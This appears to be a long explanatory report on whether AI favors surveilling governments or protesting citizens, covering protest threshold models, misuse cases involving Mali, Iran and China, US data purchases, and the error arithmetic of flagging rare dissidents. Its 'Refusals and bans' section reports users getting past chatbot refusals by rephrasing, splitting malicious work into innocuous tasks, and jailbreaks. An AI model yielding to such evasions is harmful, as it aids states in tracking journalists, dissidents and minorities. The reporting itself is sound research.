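# Does AI favor governments that watch their citizens, or citizens who protect themselves and organize?

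## What is the contest between state and citizens, and how is it measured?

Governments have always collected information about the people they rule, and people have always kept some of it from them. Artificial intelligence (AI) changes the tools on both sides. Suppose an interior ministry official wants to know who is planning a protest, and an organizer wants to plan it in secret. The official can use AI to search camera footage for a face, sort through millions of posts, or look for a way into the organizer's phone. The organizer can use it to disguise a writing style, make the phone more secure, or check whether a video of a police beating is genuine. Which side gains more matters beyond a single protest, because a ruler who can identify every opponent before they act is very hard to remove.

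### What each side needs

A ruler facing opposition needs information about opponents and the cooperation of staff. The information is hard to get because people who risk prison for complaining keep quiet, so the country seems more contented than it is. *Is there really a dictator's dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2026) traces this problem to the economist Ronald Wintrobe's argument that repression can leave an autocrat less secure by reducing what the autocrat knows about discontent. Automated surveillance appeals to rulers partly because it lets them see what people do and whom they meet, even when those people say nothing.

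The other constraint on a government is its staff, because the police officers, clerks and soldiers who carry out its orders may refuse. The political scientist Jie Lian (2026), in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, argues that AI does not remove this dependence, because a regime's enforcers can still shirk, defect or disobey however much the regime can see. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, fears that it could. The China scholar Rory Truex, in *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, quotes Amodei's warning that today's autocracies need humans to carry out their orders and humans often have limits to their cruelty, but AI-enabled autocracies would not have such limits. Lian and Amodei disagree partly because they mean different kinds of AI. Lian writes about surveillance, while Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, has in mind a system smarter than a Nobel Prize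 winner in most relevant fields and able to do anything a person can do through a computer.

Citizens need privacy, a way to coordinate, and proof when officials abuse their power. Privacy and coordination conflict because an organizer wants thousands of people to know the time and place of a gathering, and any of them could be an informer. Proof, such as a recording or a leaked document, has to convince people who were not there, and it may identify whoever supplied it.

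### Why protest depends on common knowledge

The police can easily arrest one person in a square but not a hundred thousand, so each person's decision to go depends on what the others will do. Mark Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) describes this decision using a threshold, which is the number or share of others a person must see join before joining too.

Granovetter imagined a crowd of 100 people, each with a threshold, which is the number of others who must act before that person joins. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, one person at each. The person with threshold 0 acts alone, the person with threshold 1 joins, those two are enough for the person with threshold 2, and the crowd grows until all 100 take part. If someone with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the first person still acts but nobody joins. A newspaper would describe the first crowd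 as radicals and the second as solid citizens, although 99 of the 100 people are the same.

In general, let F(x) be the share of the population whose threshold is x or lower, and r(t) the share who have joined by step t. Then r(t+1) = F(r(t)), and the crowd stops growing when F(r) = r.

Under this rule, the ministry could also shrink or stop the original crowd. If police detain the person with threshold 50 in advance, 50 people join and the other 49 wait. If fear of cameras raises everyone's threshold by one, even the first person waits for someone else, so nobody joins. People decide based on how many others they see join, so a censor who hides the first few joiners can stop the crowd without arresting anyone.

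Real crowds probably depend less on any one person than Granovetter's model implies. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, reran the model with a little randomness in each person's choices, so that people occasionally joined too early or dropped out. Small gaps in the range of thresholds then mattered much less. Even when nobody in a crowd was willing to go first, someone could start it off by chance, and these effects were stronger in larger groups. A ministry that tries to prevent a protest by finding one key person is therefore more likely to fail than Granovetter's model suggests.

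Macy and Evtushenko also describe a crowd in which everyone is eager, with a threshold of 1, meaning that each person will join once one other person has. Nobody has a threshold of 0, so they all wait. They lack common knowledge of their eagerness, which would require everyone to know that the others are eager and to know that the others know it too. In *Coordination and Common Knowledge on Communication Networks*, Korkmaz, Capra and colleagues treat protest as a coordination game, in which people gain only if they act together and so need to know that others are willing to take part.

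A field experiment on another subject shows how much this can matter. CASBS, a research center at Stanford, describes a study in which a researcher named Arias played a radio drama about violence against women. Listeners' attitudes did not change significantly when they heard it alone at home, but they did when the same program came over the village loudspeaker or at a community meeting, where each listener knew that the neighbors had heard it too. In an old Soviet joke, which Schweizer Monat repeats in a review of a book by the psychologist Steven Pinker, a man hands out blank leaflets in Moscow. When the police ask why there is nothing on them, he answers that it is all so obvious. Even blank, the leaflets let people find out that others share their opinion.

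An experiment in Hong Kong provides good evidence against treating the threshold model as a law. For *Protests as Strategic Games* (2019), Cantoni, Yang and colleagues asked more than 1,200 university students how many classmates they expected to join the city's annual July 1 march. A day before the march, they told a random subset how many classmates were planning to go. Students in this group who had guessed too low raised their estimates of turnout and became less likely to go themselves. Those who had guessed too high lowered their estimates and became more likely to go. It seems that many were content to let others march, or felt that their presence counted for more in a small crowd. Cantoni and colleagues expect this pattern in long-running movements under partly democratic governments. In a single confrontation that ends with either a dictator falling or the movement being crushed,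 they think people are more likely to join because others do. The threshold model is therefore a better guide to a sudden crisis than to a yearly march.

### Terms

Most of the contest is over what the state can learn from the organizer's phone. A message has content, which is what it says, and metadata, which is the record of who contacted whom, when and from where. End-to-end encryption scrambles a message so that only the sender's and receiver's devices can read it. This protects the content, but the company carrying the message may still hold metadata, and a list of the forty people the organizer called last night can be as useful to the ministry as the calls themselves. Spyware is software that someone secretly places on a device to capture what its user reads, writes and says. It doesn't need to break the encryption, because the phone has to unscramble a message before its owner can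 read it.

In public, the organizer may prefer pseudonymity, writing under a lasting name not publicly tied to a real identity. Unlike an anonymous leaflet, a lasting name can earn a following, but it also gives the ministry a growing body of text to study. Deanonymization means linking such an account, or a nameless record, to a real person.

An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone can download and run outside its maker's control. An organizer can run one on a laptop so that no AI company has a record of their questions, and a government ministry can use the same model for surveillance whether or not its maker's rules allow it.

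Four more terms help describe how well a search for people works. Suppose a city of one million contains 1,000 protest organizers. The base rate, which is how common targets are in the population searched, is 0.1 percent. Suppose the ministry's software flags 5,000 residents, and 800 of them are organizers. Its recall, the share of all targets that it finds, is 80 percent. Its precision, the share of flagged people who are targets, is only 16 percent. The other 4,200 residents are false positives, people wrongly flagged as targets. An official could make this system sound excellent by reporting only its recall.

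### Offense, defense and four measures

Security researchers often compare technologies by their offense-defense balance, which is how much an attacker must spend to succeed compared with how much a defender must spend to stop the attack. In the contest between state and citizens, each side both attacks and defends. The state attacks when it spies on an organizer and defends when it hides a record of torture. Citizens defend when they encrypt their chats and attack, in this sense, when they obtain that record. So a technology that favors defense everywhere would help both sides keep secrets. Strong encryption protects a protest plan and a minister's order to falsify a vote count equally well. Researchers therefore have to assess the balance separately for each kind of activity and state clearly who is trying to learn what about whom.

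Four measures make those separate comparisons possible. One is cost per target, the money and labor needed to watch one more person, break into one more phone or verify one more video. In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) say AI's main addition to the much older practice of surveillance is a dramatic fall in its cost and labor. Labor matters apart from money because each agent a ministry no longer needs is one fewer person who might refuse an order or leak a file.

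Another measure is the error rate. In *Why Technology Favors Tyranny*, the historian Yuval Noah Harari (2018) describes a Palestinian laborer who in October 2017 posted a picture of himself beside a bulldozer, captioned "Good morning!" in Arabic. Facebook's translation software rendered the caption as "Hurt them", and Israeli security forces arrested him, then released him once they realized the mistake. Citizens make errors too. An activist group that names the wrong officer in a beating harms an innocent person and gives the government a reason to dismiss its next report. Cost and error rate should be considered together, because a cheap search with poor precision lets a ministry accuse more innocent people for the same budget.

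Another factor is access, meaning who can get hold of a capability. Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, point out that China built its surveillance system over decades, on top of a dense network of neighborhood committees and local officials. A government without that history can now buy key components ready-made. Open-weight models similarly widen access for citizens, but don't give them the state's cameras, databases or power to compel a phone company.

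The last measure is response time, which is how long one side takes to adapt to the other's new capability. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) argues that the state often leads at first, because advanced surveillance is expensive and needs central coordination. Citizens then learn how the system works and find ways around it, some as simple as a mask or a coded phrase. A state with a two-year lead has enough time to break up a movement, which it may not have with a two-week lead. A capability can therefore matter much less, or much more, than it first appears to.

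### How the dispute began

The argument took roughly its present form in 2018. On January 31, the investor Peter Thiel, a founder of the data-analysis company Palantir, spoke at Stanford with Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn. According to Stanford News' *At Stanford, first Cardinal Conversation spotlights technology, politics* (2018), the moderator asked what could be done about authoritarian regimes that use technology to restrict freedom. Thiel spoke of forces of centralization and decentralization and said, "Crypto is libertarian and AI is communist." In CTOvision's fuller version, Thiel first says, "Crypto is decentralizing, AI is centralizing," then offers the slogan as a more ideological way to frame the same point. Hoffman, "optimistic, but not utopian", expected creative people to find ways of using information against repression.

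Thiel's criticism applied to the data as much as to the software. In a later speech quoted by Boing Boing (2019), he grouped AI with big data, centralized databases and surveillance, and compared the combination to the all-seeing eye of Sauron in Tolkien's novels.

That October, Harari explained how AI could favor dictatorships. Dictatorships concentrate the information and decisions that democracies spread among many people and institutions. In the twentieth century this was a handicap, because nobody at the center could process everything fast enough to decide well. But machine learning improves with more data, so a government that ignores privacy and pools the records of a billion people could get better algorithms than a society that protects privacy. Harari wrote that the dictatorships' old handicap "may become their decisive advantage". He thought it was too early to know whether blockchain,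 the shared-ledger technology behind cryptocurrencies, would counterbalance AI.

Both men wrote or spoke before the public had chatbots or capable open-weight models, which weakens the case for equating AI with centralization but does not refute it. Molly Roberts, who studies Chinese censorship, told Truex that a few companies control the best models and that most people go to those models for answers, which makes censorship easier. She also expects activists to use the same technology to fight back. Jennifer Pan, who also studies Chinese political communication, said in the same interview that no new technology favors citizens or governments in advance.

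Barez, Friend and colleagues argue in *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism* that AI favors the state because it amplifies the "power surplus" authoritarian actors already have. They want researchers to offset it by building privacy protections and tools such as real-time face scrambling. Anastasopoulos and Lian, however, argue that prediction errors limit the state, because any system must either catch innocent people or miss real opponents, and better engineering cannot remove that tradeoff.

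Sania and colleagues emphasize law and oversight. They compared six AI systems in the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia. In democracies and autocracies alike, they found pooled government data, gaps in regulation and human checks that users ignored, although they had expected the features that enable abuse to vary significantly with the type of government. Carrozza and colleagues also stress institutions, along with access to surveillance technology. They see the greatest danger in countries already undergoing autocratization, in which those in office gradually dismantle the checks on a government. Leaders there can buy in a few years a capacity for surveillance that China needed decades to build.

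## How far does AI cut the cost of watching a population?

For most of the history of surveillance, governments could collect far more than they could read. During the Vietnam War, a US Army intelligence program spied on opponents of the war, civil rights groups and feminists, and planted agents among them. Its roughly 1,500 agents compiled files on at least 100,000 Americans, according to Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* (2026). At that rate, files on the whole population, then about 200 million, would have taken about three million agents.

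Computers made it cheap to collect data on a population long before they made it cheap to analyze. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), revealed that the agency was collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. The journalist James Ball recalls in *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia* (2026) that the NSA's director wanted to "collect it all", but the agency could not analyze that much data in real time. When it had to justify the program to Congress, the only result it could show for billions of dollars was the discovery of one $8,500 donation to al-Shabab, a Somali terrorist group. Ball sees the same problem in London, where cameras are everywhere but almost nobody watches the footage, even when a cyclist wants the police to look for a stolen bike.

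Before large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, software could already analyze data in tables. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (Hussain, 2026) describes SKYNET, an NSA program in Afghanistan and Pakistan that used phone metadata from 55 million people to estimate how likely each was to have links to terrorism. But a sermon, a joke in dialect or a long argument in a chat group still needed a human reader who knew the language and the politics. LLMs can do much of that reading.

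### The steps AI can now do

Turning raw data into a file on one person involves gathering the material, translating it if necessary, linking the records that belong to that person, scoring how important or disloyal the person seems, and writing it up. The most detailed public evidence of AI doing this work comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026). It describes accounts that used Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models, for surveillance between January and July 2026, before the company banned them. Anthropic could see what these users asked Claude to do, but usually not what they did with the answers. It also chose the most notable cases, so they are a poor guide to how common such use is.

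Collecting data on people is mostly programming work, and Claude often did it in place of a programmer. Iranian operators used it to build an extension for the Firefox browser that posed as a prayer-times utility and harvested the identities of social network users. Some collection needs no language model. A China-based operator tracking Uyghurs (a mostly Muslim people from China's Xinjiang region) in Syria used separate tools to copy messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels, then gave the messages to Claude.

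That operator knew no Arabic. Claude turned the chatter into structured records in Chinese, matched identities across platforms, and picked out people who were short of money or separated from their families. It also translated replies in real time while the operator tried to recruit informants. Twenty years ago this would have taken an analyst and an Arabic linguist, probably one who knew the Syrian dialect. Anthropic judges with only low confidence that the operator was a contractor for Chinese state security, but the work needed fewer people whoever the employer was.

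ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, used a Palantir tool called FALCON-SA to connect people and organizations across government and commercial databases. Such tools have typically linked records by a shared detail, such as a name or phone number. An LLM can also link them by what people wrote and how they wrote it, according to Just Security. It can take in reports, transcripts and posts that nobody has sorted into categories, which removes a good deal of the clerical work that comes before analysis.

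One example of AI scoring is a commercial surveillance product. An account that Anthropic links to S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean surveillance vendor, gave Claude about 25 social media posts at a time. Claude returned each author's location, political leanings and demographic group, with a confidence rating for each finding. The six groups included clerical, military, youth and diaspora. The product targeted people in Iran and the Persian Gulf, and its finished briefings were in formal Arabic, in the style of a government report. Anthropic banned the account in June 2026, while the product was still a pilot, and found no evidence that anyone had used its later stages on real targets. If the vendor finishes the product with another model, any government with the money could buy it.

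### The price of reading everyone

AI companies usually charge by the token, a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. Suppose a government wants a model to read 2,000 tokens, or about 1,500 words, from each of 25 million people every day. That is 50 billion tokens a day. At $0.10 per million tokens, an assumed price for a small, cheap model, the reading would cost $5,000 a day, or about seven cents per person per year. At $1 per million tokens it would cost $50,000 a day, and at $10 it would cost $500,000.

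If people did the reading instead, at 250 words a minute, each would need six minutes for one citizen's 1,500 words. A reader could cover 80 citizens in an eight-hour shift without a break, so covering everyone would take 312,500 shifts every day. Even at $5 a shift, wages would come to nearly $1.6 million a day, about 300 times the cost of the model at $0.10 per million tokens and three times its cost at $10. The government would also have to trust all those readers not to warn their friends, whereas with a model it needs to trust only the people who run the system.

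The calculation leaves out several costs. The government first has to obtain the messages by tapping phone networks, compelling companies or hacking. If people mostly talk instead of typing, it also has to transcribe the audio, which takes more computing power and adds mistakes, especially in languages that speech software handles poorly. Text is cheap to store, since 1,500 words from each of 25 million people take up only about 225 gigabytes, but recorded calls need far more space. The model's output adds to the bill too, and companies generally charge more for output tokens than for input tokens. A government that runs an open-weight model on its own machines pays for chips, electricity and technicians instead of token fees.

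The largest omission is the work that follows the reading. If the model flags one person in a thousand, officers have 25,000 people to check each day. At ten minutes per flag, an officer gets through 48 in a shift, so the ministry needs about 520 officers for the checking alone. Questioning or following even a small share of those people would take many more. AI therefore lowers the total cost most for a government that wants a daily summary of who is angry about what. It saves much less for a government that intends to act on every name, and a search that produces many false positives wastes more of the officers' time.

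### Mali's interception platform

In Mali, AI replaced software engineers in building a surveillance platform. Anthropic found that a single consultant, probably based in the capital, Bamako, had used Claude to build the platform, Lakana 360, for the state intelligence service. It covers all three national mobile operators and about 25 million SIM cards, and collects call records, text messages and voice calls. It also recognizes speakers by voice after they change SIM cards, flags people who use encryption or a VPN, infers secret meetings, and matches people against the national biometric registry. An officer can enter any phone number and receive a dossier written by a language model.

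Malian law requires a court order before anyone discloses certain surveillance records, and the consultant designed the platform to get around that restriction. The part that writes dossiers originally had a warrant check, but Claude's user had it switched off by default and set the system to keep data indefinitely. An officer using this platform doesn't have to ask anyone for a customer's records, whereas under an older arrangement a phone company employee might have asked to see the court order first. The case gives some support to Amodei's worry about AI replacing people who might refuse, although the platform still needs officers to detain the people it finds.

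The figure of 25 million is the number of SIM cards within the platform's reach, not the number of people under investigation, and many people own more than one SIM card. Anthropic doesn't say how many dossiers officers have requested. It notes that the US State Department and Human Rights Watch have documented Malian security services detaining and abducting opposition figures, journalists and civil-society members, but it doesn't connect any of those cases to Lakana 360. It also doesn't estimate how many engineers the consultant would have had to hire without AI. The saving was probably large, because a national interception system would ordinarily take a sizable team or a foreign vendor to build.

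### Offices in Iran and China

In the Iranian case, two units that shared no code or staff fed the same central case-management system, called Arman. A person's file in Arman held their national ID, beliefs, criminal record and social media accounts, and had a tab labeled "action". Anthropic has high confidence that both units worked with Iran's paramilitary domestic security bodies, and it banned 16 accounts.

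One of the units, an organization with seven departments and offices across Iran's provinces, claimed to have surveilled and profiled 6,388 Iranians in a single year. It used Claude to build a web interface for Arman and to analyze 155,216 tweets, from which it named 39 opposition and diaspora accounts. The other, based in the city of Qom, used Claude for its engineering work. Besides the Firefox extension, it built a tool to find out who was behind a phone number, another to unmask users of messaging apps, a fake page that collected national ID numbers, and a bot that filed mass complaints against Telegram accounts.

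These numbers are small. In a country of about 90 million, 6,388 profiles cover one person in 14,000, and they amount to fewer than 18 a day across the whole organization. The figure is the organization's own claim, and nobody can work out how much AI added without knowing how many people it profiled before it had Claude. If the tweets averaged 25 words, one analyst could have read them all in about 32 working days. Claude saved that unit perhaps that much time, plus the work of tracing who was connected to whom.

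China's security offices used Claude for more routine paperwork. Three of the banned accounts were used for "stability maintenance", the party-state's term for suppressing unrest and dissent. A city's cyber police unit automated the collection of online material, queried a government surveillance database, and sent supervisors daily reports on politically sensitive incidents. The online accounts it watched included "Teacher Li Is Not Your Teacher", which republishes protest footage and censored news. A police academy student used Claude to pick out ten private citizens for what the security services call "control", which can mean intercepting people before they file a complaint, summoning them for questioning, or tracking their movements.

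The third account belonged to a local state security bureau that produced daily briefings on dissidents abroad. The bureau asked Claude for the gathering point, route and end point of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver, and for details of Uyghur cultural events in Turkey. It then wrote a manual on its method for other staff, including a prompt that told Claude to play an intelligence analyst serving the state. The manual suggests that using AI had become routine at the bureau, which is harder to stop with a ban than one employee's experiment would be.

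A separate Chinese operation practiced "public opinion monitoring", which means tracking and managing what people say online. Claude scored news articles and posts by political sensitivity, replaced terms such as "Taiwan government" with "Taiwan authorities", and drafted briefings that sometimes recommended action by particular ministries. Anthropic believes, with medium confidence, that a contractor ran it for government clients. The pipeline handled between 15 and somewhat more than 30 foreign articles a day. One person could read that many in a couple of hours, so AI was doing the work of a translator and a report writer, on a scale far too small to monitor a whole population's messages.

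In its overview of the surveillance cases, Anthropic says that a Chinese religious-affairs intelligence unit had shrunk from many teams of analysts to a single office, which used an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. Its targets ranged from public figures to private citizens and included Catholic cardinals, the leaders of the Presbyterian Church in Taiwan, Tibetan Buddhist groups, and followers of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans. Claude filled in templates that asked for each target's activities related to China, scandals, and "grab handles", meaning weaknesses that officials could exploit.

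If "thousands" means at least 2,000 a month, the office was producing at least 24,000 investigations a year, nearly four times the number of profiles that the seven-department Iranian organization claimed. But an "investigation" could be anything from a long dossier to a paragraph in a daily digest. The fuller account of the case describes one operator running four streams of work, and gives no number of analysts before or after the office began using Claude. The case is therefore good evidence that one person with Claude can do work that once took a team, but weaker evidence that China has cut the teams.

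Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, says in Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* that AI is making state surveillance cheaper and more efficient without fundamentally changing whom governments target. Nearly all the operations targeted communities that the same governments had pursued for years. The cases show that AI made paperwork and software cheaper to produce, but Anthropic doesn't report how many arrests, interrogations or abandoned protests followed, and some of the reports may have gone unread.

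Some evidence comes from outside Anthropic. In 2023, the journalism network Forbidden Stories described S2T's surveillance product from a brochure it found in leaked Colombian military files, and the brochure closely matches what Anthropic saw. Hussain also cites OpenAI, which in February 2025 banned China-linked accounts that were using ChatGPT to debug a tool for spotting human rights demonstrations on social media. Two competing companies have therefore found similar customers, though neither can see what a government does with a model that runs on the government's own computers.

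### Refusals and bans

Claude declined to help the operator in the Syrian case with covert interrogation or with creating fake personas on a large scale, and it refused the Iranian units when they asked openly for profiles or propaganda. But it did not refuse many of these users' requests for surveillance software, probably in part because it is often hard to tell from code what it is for. For example, a bank's fraud department and a secret police force could both use a program that looks up the owner of a phone number.

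Users also got past refusals by rephrasing their requests. In the stability-maintenance case, Claude refused to take in material and produce a weekly report, but after further prompting it wrote the guidance that named the ten citizens. In another of those cases, it complied over many sessions without triggering any safeguard. A different Iranian developer, who was building malware to use against people inside Iran, had nine of ten openly malicious requests refused, but had more success after breaking the project into small web-development tasks that each looked harmless.

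Hussain found similar weaknesses in ChatGPT after submitting 110 surveillance requests through its public website between March and May 2026. The requests covered tasks such as planning a camera network, locating a person and writing facial recognition code. ChatGPT gave substantive help with 33 of the 55 plain requests. The other 55 were jailbreaks, prompts worded to get around a model's safeguards, and 40 succeeded. Some replies opened with a refusal but then supplied working code or detailed instructions.

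The 60 and 73 percent success rates can't be compared to measure the effect of jailbreaking, because the two sets covered different scenarios. Hussain designed them to explore what ChatGPT could produce, not to estimate how often it complies with surveillance requests in general. Still, ChatGPT helped with 33 of the 55 plain requests, so getting its help often didn't take much skill at deception.

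Banning an account stops future help from that company, but it doesn't disable software the company's model has already helped build. Lakana 360, which Claude helped design and write, runs on computers in Mali with locally stored language models. Anthropic's ban on the consultant interrupted further development but left the working platform untouched. Klein told Axios that other banned or frustrated users had moved to open models. None of the surveillance cases involved Anthropic's most powerful models, so keeping the strongest systems away from governments would not have prevented them.

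When a secret police force uses a hosted model, someone outside the country may be watching. Anthropic discovered Lakana 360 because the consultant built it on an American company's servers. A consultant who uses an open-weight model from the start leaves no record there. As open-weight models improve, outsiders will probably learn about fewer of these projects, even if governments undertake more.

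### Buying the data in the United States

A government can sometimes watch its citizens by buying data about them instead of tapping their phones. Apps and websites record where people go, what they read and what they buy, and companies called data brokers sell the records to customers that include US agencies.

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the government needs a warrant to make phone companies hand over seven days of a customer's location history. In June 2026, in *Chatrie v. United States*, it extended this reasoning to shorter periods, because even a brief record could reveal a visit to a psychiatrist or a political rally. But agencies argue that they can still buy similar data without a warrant, because these rulings apply only when the government compels a company to produce records.

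Just Security collects what reporters and members of Congress have uncovered about the US military's data purchases. US Special Operations Command bought access to location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads worldwide. Several branches of the military have reportedly bought access to a database of internet traffic that grows by over 100 billion records a day and in some cases includes browsing history or message contents. The Pentagon does not count such purchases as mass domestic surveillance.

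Governments can collect data by buying it, but until recently they had no practical way to read it all. An analyst with 100 billion new records a day had to start with something specific, such as a name, a phone number or a place. With an LLM, the analyst can start with an opinion and look for people likely to act on it. For example, Just Security describes asking who in a dataset is likely to join a protest against ICE or organize an anti-abortion rally. The model may answer badly, but such questions used to be too expensive to ask. Axios' *AI's mass surveillance problem* (2026) reports that Amodei, whose company was in a dispute with the Pentagon over how the military could use Claude, wrote that such surveillance is legal "only because the law has not yet caught up".

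In 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would stop federal agencies from buying certain data they would otherwise need a warrant to get, but the Senate did not take it up. Similar bills are pending. A 2024 policy framework for intelligence agencies calls for extra protection for sensitive purchased data but lets each agency decide what is sensitive. In June 2026 the Trump administration withdrew the Biden administration's rules on AI in national security. The replacement requires agencies to respect civil liberties when they use AI but does not explain how.

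In September 2026 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence published its first report on these purchases, with statistics on how much sensitive data the intelligence agencies buy and some of what they spend on it. *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement's Data-Buying Transparency?* (Sherman, 2026) points out that federal law enforcement is now even further behind the intelligence agencies in disclosing its purchases. This gap matters for domestic politics because agencies such as the FBI and ICE have more direct power over people inside the country than the CIA does.

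### Intelligence agencies

Intelligence agencies also collect their own citizens' communications while watching foreigners. Under Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, American companies must hand over the communications of approved foreign targets. If an American writes to one of those targets, the messages enter the database, and agencies can search them without a warrant. Congress let Section 702 lapse on June 12, 2026, but surveillance under existing court certifications can continue until March 2027, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Security Without a Blank Check* (2026). The group, which campaigns for AI regulation, supports a bill that would require a warrant before agencies search for Americans' messages.

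Patel argues in *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* (2026) that LLMs erode the rules that protect Americans in such programs. A warrant rule works well enough when an investigator wants to look up a particular American, because a judge can ask what that person is suspected of. But it is less clear what a judge should ask when the investigator has nobody in mind and wants a model to list everyone who fits a description.

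In Britain, the evidence covers investment and intentions more than results. *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, published in November 2026 by the campaign group Privacy International, was pieced together from leaked documents, procurement requests and public statements. It concludes that intelligence agencies appear to use AI to make sense of huge quantities of public and private data, and that their systems can probably analyze sentiment, map relationships, predict movements and identify targets. In 2025 the government gave its national security investment fund another £330 million over four years for technologies with both civilian and security uses, which may include AI. The heads of MI6 and the CIA said in 2024 that their agencies were using AI for tasks from summarizing to finding key information in large amounts of data.

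Privacy International thinks the change could be as significant for surveillance as the spread of the unencrypted internet in the 1990s, which suddenly put a great many private messages within agencies' reach. It qualifies its main findings with "appear" and "likely", and does not say how many people the agencies' systems cover or how many analysts the systems have replaced. Computer Weekly also warned that AI could let investigations reach far more people than before, in an article about a British study that found the public knows little about the work of national security agencies.

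Outsiders have few ways to check how intelligence agencies use AI. The British government exempts its agencies from many of its AI rules, and no one reviews the agencies' requests and publishes the worst ones, as Anthropic's investigators do with its users' requests. The public therefore knows more about how a consultant in Bamako used AI than about how MI6 uses it.

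## Does automated surveillance find the right people, and does it stop protest?

Automated analysis lets a government flag more people, but they may be the wrong people. Even then, the surveillance may frighten enough people to prevent protests. Accuracy and the effect on protest are therefore separate questions, and researchers have mostly studied them separately.

### The calibration dilemma

Software that looks for opponents usually gives each person a score, and an official has to decide how high a score justifies action. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this choice "the autocrat's calibration dilemma". If the cutoff is low, the government catches more real opponents but also punishes people who have done nothing, and those people learn that obedience doesn't keep them safe. Raising the cutoff spares more innocent people but misses more opponents, who can organize while the government believes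 the country is calm. Having an officer confirm each alert prevents some mistakes, but the alerts pile up and the government loses the speed of automation.

They argue that better AI will not remove the dilemma, partly because active dissidents are so rare that even a very accurate search produces mostly false alarms. People also adapt. Once they suspect that the police are tracking certain words, routes or contacts, they change their slang, leave their phones at home or move to private chats, and a model trained on last month's behavior predicts this month's poorly.

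The remaining reason is that local officials have an incentive to misreport, because their superiors judge them by the numbers they submit. They have reason to hide incidents when the central government demands stability, and to inflate threats when it demands vigilance. A model trained on these records may flag the kinds of people the local police found it convenient to accuse, and its output will still look like objective data. Companies selling the software may also overstate its reliability.

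### The arithmetic of rare targets

Anastasopoulos and Lian illustrate the first reason with a population of one million that contains ten real threats. Suppose a test flags 99 percent of real threats and clears 99 percent of everyone else. It will correctly flag about ten people. It will also wrongly flag 1 percent of the other 999,990, or about 10,000 people, so only about one flag in a thousand is correct.

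In general, if p is the base rate, s the recall, and f the share of innocent people that the test flags, then

precision = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f).

When p is tiny, the innocent people in the second term far outnumber the targets in the first. Accuracy can also mislead. If 10 people in a million are targets, a test that flags nobody is 99.999 percent accurate but finds none of them.

Anastasopoulos and Lian go too far in concluding that no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic, because the ministry can run a second check on only the 10,000 or so people whom the first one flagged. If the second check is also 99 percent accurate and its errors are independent of the first's, it clears all but about 100 of the innocent people and keeps nearly all the targets. A third such check would leave about one innocent person.

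| Independent checks | Targets still flagged | Innocent people still flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.9 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 9.8 | 100 | 9% |
| 3 | 9.7 | 1 | 91% |

Computing power helps with this, since a ministry that could never afford to have a model closely read a million people's messages might easily afford it for 10,000. A better first test would also help. If it wrongly flagged one innocent person in 10,000 instead of one in 100, it would produce 100 false alarms among a million people, even without the closer reading.

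The table assumes that the checks make independent errors, but real errors are often related. A journalist who covers protests attends marches, phones organizers and reads banned websites, so checks of her location, contacts and reading will probably all flag her. Suppose that 5 percent of the 10,000 innocent people are like her and would be flagged by any check. After the second check, those 500 remain along with about 95 others, and after the third there are still about 500, so precision stays near 2 percent however many checks the ministry adds.

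Different checks can also miss the same person for the same reason. An organizer who leaves her phone at home escapes every check that uses phone data. Some future protesters leave no trace of their intent because they have not yet decided whether to protest. Their decision may depend on how many others join, which existing files on them cannot show.

The dilemma is real, but it is milder for a ministry with several kinds of data and cheap computing than for one with a single list of keywords.

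### Why a government may tolerate the mistakes

Anastasopoulos and Lian assume that false positives hurt the government because they waste officers' time and anger the public. The harm depends on what the ministry does to the people it flags. If it arrests 10,000 innocent people, their families and friends will notice. If it sends each of them a warning text or quietly refuses them a train ticket, the harm to the government is much smaller, and the warning may discourage a few who were unsure whether to protest.

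The targets may not be rare either. People planning an armed revolt might number ten in a million, but a ministry looking for everyone who might join a march could be seeking 5 percent of the population, or 50,000 people in a million. The same 99 percent test would then flag 49,500 of them and 9,500 other people, so about 84 percent of those flagged would be actual targets.

Automated surveillance that makes mistakes can still be useful to a ruler if it identifies discontented people better than guessing would, because the alternatives make mistakes too. Xu (2020) argues that a dictator who can't tell who is discontented has to buy off many people, and that digital surveillance lets the dictator spend less on this and repress selected individuals instead.

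Some evidence suggests that the public backlash can be mild. *Under Watchful Eyes* (Guo, 2024) reports a survey in China in which many people did not feel personally at risk from surveillance and rarely heard of cases involving people like themselves. About 46 percent had no interest in petitions or protests. Among respondents shown an official message about how surveillance helps care for children and the elderly, support for expanding it rose by nearly one point on a seven-point scale. The survey barely covered minority regions such as Xinjiang, where people have far more reason to feel targeted, and respondents in China may hesitate to criticize surveillance to a stranger. Still, a government can make many mistakes before most people notice if those mistakes fall on a minority.

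### Health codes and street cameras

China's health codes are Anastasopoulos and Lian's main example of mistakes that people did notice. During the COVID-19 pandemic, an app gave each person a green, yellow or red status, which could determine whether they were allowed to travel, enter a public building or leave home. The system sent some people into quarantine without a clear explanation or a workable way to appeal. In 2022, when depositors in Henan province tried to travel to protest over their frozen bank accounts, local officials reportedly turned their codes red.

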